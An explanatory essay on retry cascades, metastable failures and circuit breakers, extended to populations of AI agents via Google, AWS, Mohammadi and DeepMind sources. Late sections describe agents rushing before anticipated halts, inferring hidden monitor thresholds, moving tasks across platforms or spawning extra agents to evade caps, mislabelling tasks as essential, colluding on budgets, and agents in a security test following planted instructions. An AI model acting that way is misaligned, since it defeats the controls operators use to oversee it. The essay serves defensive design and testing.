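A program that gets an error or no answer usually resends its request. In an example from Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a web page calls a frontend server, which calls a backend, which calls a database. If the database is overloaded and each of the three layers above it makes up to four attempts, one click can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database. With five layers and three attempts at each, the number is 243, according to the Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*.

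AI agents can add more layers of retries. The library that sends an agent's requests may retry a failed request, the program that runs the agent may repeat the failed step, and the model may then try another route.

Google's *Handling Overload* describes two limits on retries. Each request gets at most three attempts, and each client (a program that sends requests) retries only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. If nearly every request fails, the first limit alone lets traffic grow to almost three times its original level. Adding the second holds it to 1.1 times. Google also lets only the layer directly above the failing one retry. For three layers, the worst cases are:

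| Rule | Attempts on the database per original request |
|---|---|
| Up to four attempts at every layer | 64 |
| Up to three attempts at every layer | 27 |
| Up to three attempts, only at the layer above the database | 3 |
| Retries limited to 10% of requests at every layer | about 1.33 |

The software that Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives its customers for calling its services has a retry budget by default, and AWS's *Retry behavior* describes it as a token bucket. Each retry takes tokens out and successful requests put tokens back, so a program whose requests keep failing soon runs out of retries.

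### Overload that outlasts its cause

In Google's example of a retry cascade, a backend that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and clients retry those a second later, along with 10,100 new requests. The backend then rejects 200, then 300, and so on.

If rejecting a request took no work, this would end soon after demand fell below capacity. But suppose a rejection takes a fifth as much work as an answer. Each extra request then causes 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 extra rejections, because the work of rejecting displaces requests that the backend would have answered. If every rejected request returns as a retry, the gain of the loop is 1.25. The outcome when demand drops back to 9,000 a second depends on how bad the overload has become:

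| Rejected in one second | Arriving in the next second | Rejected in the next second |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 13,000 | 3,750 |
| 5,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |
| 6,000 | 15,000 | 6,250 |

The overload keeps growing when rejections exceed 5,000 a second, although the backend could easily handle the 9,000 original requests. If retries were limited to 10% of original requests, only about 9,900 requests would arrive, and the overload would end within a second.

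A metastable failure is one that persists after its trigger is gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021) introduced a general framework for these failures. Its main practical argument, which Brooker (2021) quotes, is that the root cause is the feedback loop that sustains the failure, because many triggers can lead to the same state. Removing one trigger still leaves the system vulnerable to the others.

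Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. They attribute at least four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade to such failures. Retries sustained more than half of the incidents they studied, and engineers recovered from over 55% by directly reducing the load. The 55% figure may be too high for metastable failures in general, because the search treated load reduction as one of the signs of such a failure.

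Operators often accept the risk for the sake of efficiency. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a database that can handle 300 requests a second supports 3,000 because a cache answers 90% of them. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) shows that engineers can use a performance model to predict, before an outage, the conditions under which a service is vulnerable.

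A large AWS outage in October 2025 followed the same course. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a database fault lasted from 23:48 to 02:25 Pacific time. During the fault, the program that manages AWS's physical servers lost its leases on many of them, and it can start new virtual machines only on servers with a valid lease. When the database recovered, the program had so many leases to renew that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. The program made no progress until engineers limited incoming work and began restarting its hosts at 04:14. It had all its leases back by 05:28.

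Besides limiting retries, a server can break such a loop by changing the order in which it handles requests. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30, with clients that retry every four steps. After a strong enough surge, the backlog grew without limit even though new requests had returned to 30 per step, because the server spent its time on retries of requests it had already answered. Serving original requests before retries can prevent this. A platform for AI agents could likewise handle tasks from people before actions triggered by other agents.

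### Why a cap bounds n and a halt does not

A retry budget directly limits the branching ratio, n, which in a steady stream of requests is the share triggered by earlier requests. If retries make up at most 10% of requests, n is at most 0.1, and each original request leads to at most 1/(1 − 0.1) = 1.11 requests, including itself. Google gives this figure as 1.1.

The same arithmetic would apply to agents. If a platform kept triggered actions to at most half of all actions, cascades would average at most two actions, however strongly the agents tended to react.

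A halt leaves n unchanged until activity crosses a threshold. Suppose n is 2, each round of reactions takes one second, and the platform stops all agents once a cascade reaches 1,000 actions, after about ten rounds. If the count reaches the breaker five seconds late, the cascade will have grown to about 32,000 actions. The delay multiplies the cascade's size by roughly n raised to the number of rounds in the delay, so the increase would be only 2.5-fold if n were 1.2. An operator must therefore know n and the speed of reactions to set a safe threshold for a halt, but needs neither to set a cap.

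A cap requires the platform to identify which actions are triggered. A program can identify its own retries, but Moltbook recorded no parent for posts that agents wrote after reading comments. Agents might also learn to label reactions as new tasks.

A cap set for normal conditions can also be too high once a cascade has done damage. In another of Google's examples, a service that is healthy at 10,000 requests a second starts crashing at 11,000. If only a tenth of its servers are still healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second for the service to recover.

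Mandatory delays need no threshold and no record of what triggered what. A platform could hold every reply between agents for a few seconds. But a delay lowers n only if some reactions lapse during the wait. Brooker (2022) argues that making clients wait longer between attempts does not cure a long overload when there are many clients, because each new one arrives with no information that others have backed off. In Farahbakhsh and colleagues' simulation, however, increasing the wait after each failed attempt eliminated the failure. Demand in that simulation was below capacity, so the server could catch up and answer many requests before their next retry was due.

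Limits that each client applies separately also become less reliable as the number of clients grows. *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (Brooker, 2022) simulated 100 clients calling a service that failed at random. In one strategy, each client had a circuit breaker that stopped its retries once failures passed a threshold. These breakers began tripping at about half the intended failure rate because each client estimated the rate from its own small sample.

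Brooker then divided the same traffic among 1,000 clients. The breakers tripped too early and almost eliminated retries, while the token buckets, which started full, emptied too slowly to limit retries much. If each of 1,000 agents starts with ten tokens, together they can send up to 10,000 retries before all the buckets are empty. Clients that shared information would behave differently, but they would have to find and communicate with one another. The simulation shows how poorly separate limits reflect the failure rate, but Brooker did not model overload, so it does not show the cascade that could follow.

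### Fifty careful buyers and one price alert

Even a perfect cap on triggered actions does not limit how agents respond to a common shock. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates such a shock with fifty purchasing agents. Each handles one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000 at a limited rate. An alert about rising supplier prices makes buying attractive to all of them for 50 time steps. Some of the money is recoverable if a purchase turns out badly, and the owner tolerates total losses of up to $250,000.

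With only the limits on each agent, losses averaged 2.4 times the tolerance and exceeded it in all 300 runs, although every order was within the rules. Larger fleets did worse:

| Number of agents | Loss with limits on each agent | Loss with a shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within tolerance | About 0.48 times tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 times tolerance | About 0.48 times |
| 200 | 9.7 times | About 0.48 times |
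| 1,000 | 48 times | About 0.48 times |

The figures in the middle column grow because there are more agents, not because of a cascade. Each agent adds about 4.8% of the tolerance, whether there are 50 agents or 1,000. Mohammadi kept the tolerance at $250,000 throughout, though an owner with 1,000 agents might well tolerate more. Still, the result shows that testing agents one at a time, or in small fleets, can miss a large risk even when n is zero.

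The shared budget works before each purchase:

1. An agent proposes a purchase. The trusted software that runs the agents estimates how much of the price would be unrecoverable in a bad case. It does not rely on the agent's own estimate.
2. The software checks whether this amount fits within what remains of three budgets: the agent's, its team's and the owner's.
3. If it fits, the software reserves the amount in all three at once, so no other agent can spend it. Otherwise it refuses the purchase or refers it to someone with authority to approve it.
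4. The software confirms the charge when the purchase goes through and releases it if the agent cancels.

The software counted 52% of each purchase's value against the tolerance, which is the loss in a bad case. The average loss was only 25%, so losses stayed at about 0.48 of the tolerance (25/52).

Mohammadi also tested a breaker that stopped all purchases once losses reached the tolerance. Losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance when the breaker had current loss data and at 2.2 times when its data was 50 steps old. The price alert lasted only 50 steps, so the delayed breaker stopped very little, and losses came close to the 2.4 times the tolerance that 50 agents reached without a breaker. A larger fleet would make more purchases during the same delay.

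The budget also had drawbacks. It allowed all routine purchases before the alert but only 14% of the purchases that the alert prompted. Once agents had used it up, even routine purchases had to wait until the owner renewed it. Doubling the budget allowed more purchases but let losses exceed the tolerance in up to a third of runs.

Agents can also compete for a shared budget. In one test, a misbehaving team used so much of it that a well-behaved team could complete only 48% of its work. Giving each team its own share of the budget raised this to 89%.

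The hardest part is estimating the losses. Charging half the correct amount let losses exceed the tolerance in 32% of runs. When the shared event also reduced the recoverable share from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, while the budget's own records showed no problem. Raising the charges during the event helped only if the software detected the event almost immediately. With a five-step delay, losses still exceeded the tolerance in 39% of runs, and a ten-step delay was no better than never detecting the event. The budget can work before losses appear, but it still depends on timely information about how large they will be.

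Mohammadi assumed that agents respond alike to the same event, and recordings of real language-model agents support this. In a public security test, agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instructions, and on average 84% of those that encountered a given instruction took the same external action. The agents ran separately, so the test shows their response to a common shock but doesn't measure how often they would trigger one another.

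### What the proposed breakers would do

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, contains the most detailed proposal for a circuit breaker on a whole population of agents. Under this proposal, AI agents would trade and delegate work inside a controlled market, separate from the open internet and the financial system. Automatic monitors would watch for volatility, sudden growth in transactions between agents, a group of agents taking over unusual amounts of resources, and a surge in new tools.

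The proposed circuit breaker would respond in stages. The mildest responses would raise transaction costs or limit request rates for particular agents or parts of the market. The strongest would pause all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only after analysis had identified the problem and any necessary containment was in place.

The first stage could reduce n without stopping any agent, because agents react less often if each reaction costs more. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a small permanent tax on interactions between agents, which would take effect before any threshold is crossed, though they warn that it has its own risks. They give no numbers for any threshold.

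*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, discusses who could operate such controls. An organisation can set hard limits on how often its agents act, how many resources they use and how often they call tools. These limits can apply to each agent or to a group that works together, and Mohammadi's results support setting them for the group. Organisations that share a platform can agree on common rules, but no central party can enforce a shutdown on the open internet.

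The Australian work also discusses monitoring whole populations by mapping which agents influence which others, an idea from Tomašev and colleagues. The map is meant to find groups with abilities that no single agent has, but it could also supply the matrix needed to calculate a spectral radius. The infrastructure to build such a map in open environments does not yet exist.

The closest thing to an official proposal for financial markets comes from a speech by Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, on 30 June 2026. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) discussed AI agents that respond alike to the same triggers. She asked whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank is exploring this in simulations with Germany's central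 bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements.

Breeden did not say what such a breaker would measure or who would operate it. Unlike existing market-wide halts, a breaker for faulty AI models would need evidence within seconds or minutes that a model was at fault. If the fault lay in a single company's model, stopping only the agents that use it would leave other traders free to buy. But exchanges would first have to know which orders came from which model.

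| Proposal | What it measures | What triggers it | What it stops | Who would operate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered breaker (Tomašev and colleagues) | Volatility, transactions, use of resources, new tools | Thresholds, not yet set | Particular agents first, then all non-essential activity | The agent market, under human overseers |
| Agent-level limits (*Risks and Controls*) | Actions, resource use and tool calls | A hard limit for each agent or group | That agent or group | The organisation that deploys the agents |
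| Population monitoring (*Risks and Controls*) | Which agents influence which | No trigger set | Nothing by itself | Shared infrastructure that does not yet exist |
| Market-wide guardrail (Breeden) | Not specified | A market meltdown caused by faulty AI models | Some or all trading | Not specified |

Breeden also thinks it is unrealistic to rely on a person to check every action an agent takes. Some automatic limit therefore seems likely if agents come to trade on a large scale. At the time of the speech, trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research.

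### False alarms and the cost of stopping

A population safely below the threshold can still produce large cascades, which a breaker cannot easily distinguish from the start of a runaway one. With n = 0.9 and Poisson offspring, about 1.7% of cascades exceed 100 events, so a breaker set to trip at 100 would go off about 17 times a day on a platform with 1,000 outside events a day.

Automatic protection can cause the shortage it is supposed to prevent. During the October 2025 outage, AWS's health checks tested new servers before their network connections were ready. The servers alternated between passing and failing, which overloaded the health-check system. An automatic safeguard then took healthy capacity out of service, and customers' connections failed until engineers switched the safeguard off at 09:36. AWS has since announced a limit on how much capacity the safeguard can remove at a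 time.

The Amazon Builders' Library recommends token buckets over circuit breakers because a breaker switches a system abruptly between two modes, which makes the system hard to test, and can greatly lengthen recovery. A token bucket reduces retries without cutting off all requests, so a false alarm does less harm.

Stopping agents interrupts useful work even when the alarm is real. AWS's limits on incoming work helped its systems recover, but customers kept getting errors for hours when they tried to start new machines, and operations returned to normal only at 13:50. When work resumed, the backlog of delayed network changes slowed the next system in the chain. A platform that pauses thousands of agents and keeps their tasks could face a similar surge when it restarts them.

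Agents may also stop halfway through a task, for example after paying for a flight but before recording the booking. If the agent repeats its last step when it restarts, it might pay twice. The usual protection is to give each payment a unique number so that the seller ignores a repeat. Tomašev and colleagues want the system to keep track of work that a stopped agent has delegated, because otherwise the agents doing that work would continue.

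Google reduces the harm by labelling requests with one of four levels of importance and rejecting the least important first. A request inherits the level of the request that caused it. Agents could use the same scheme, and Tomašev and colleagues' exemption for essential activity requires something like it. The platform or a trusted third party would have to assign the labels, since an agent trying to finish its task has a reason to label it essential.

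### Agents that rush, move or multiply

An agent that expects a halt has a reason to act before it, as traders do when the magnet effect pulls prices towards a threshold. Tomašev and colleagues would hide the details of the monitoring so that agents cannot exploit them. This may not work for long, because agents that have been through several halts could infer the threshold. Secrecy also makes it harder for honest users to plan around a halt.

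Budgets create a similar rush. When little remains, agents have a reason to reserve it before others do, whether or not they need it. When Mohammadi limited each agent or team to 5% of the budget, colluding attackers could move $200,000, down from $459,000. A gradual cap may also cause less of a rush than a halt, since each action is only a little harder to take than the one before.

A general-purpose agent may also evade a cap on one platform by doing the same task on another, and neither platform's operator would see the whole cascade. A limit at the model provider or in the payment system would cover many platforms at once, but it would miss agents that run on their owners' computers and actions that are free.

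The easiest way to evade a per-agent limit is to create more agents. *Risks and Controls* cites security researchers who could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, or nearly 90 agents per known owner. If each agent may take 20 actions a day, an owner with 90 agents can take 1,800. Limits therefore have to apply to owners, which is one reason Tomašev and colleagues want every agent to carry an identity tied to a verified person or company.

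### Testing breakers on live agents

Engineers have used retry budgets for years, but the published figures for their effect come mostly from worst-case arithmetic and engineers' own accounts. Retries are also simpler than the actions of AI agents, which can change their plans when a limit stops them. Mohammadi's agents followed fixed probabilities and did not respond when refused. Tomašev and colleagues describe their framework as preparation for a future network of agents.

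A platform could first run a breaker that records when it would have tripped but doesn't stop anything. This would show how often the breaker gives false alarms in ordinary use, but not how agents would behave if they expected a real halt. Google recommends testing systems past their breaking point and checking whether they recover without human help. A platform could do this with a copy of its agent population.

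To test caps, the platform could divide agents into groups that rarely interact and randomly assign a cap to each group. It would have to record both the actions the cap blocked and those it allowed. The total would roughly estimate how many actions each event would have triggered without the cap, while the cap kept the actual cascades small. Agents that retry blocked actions would inflate this estimate, so the log would need to mark repeated attempts, as retry counters already do.
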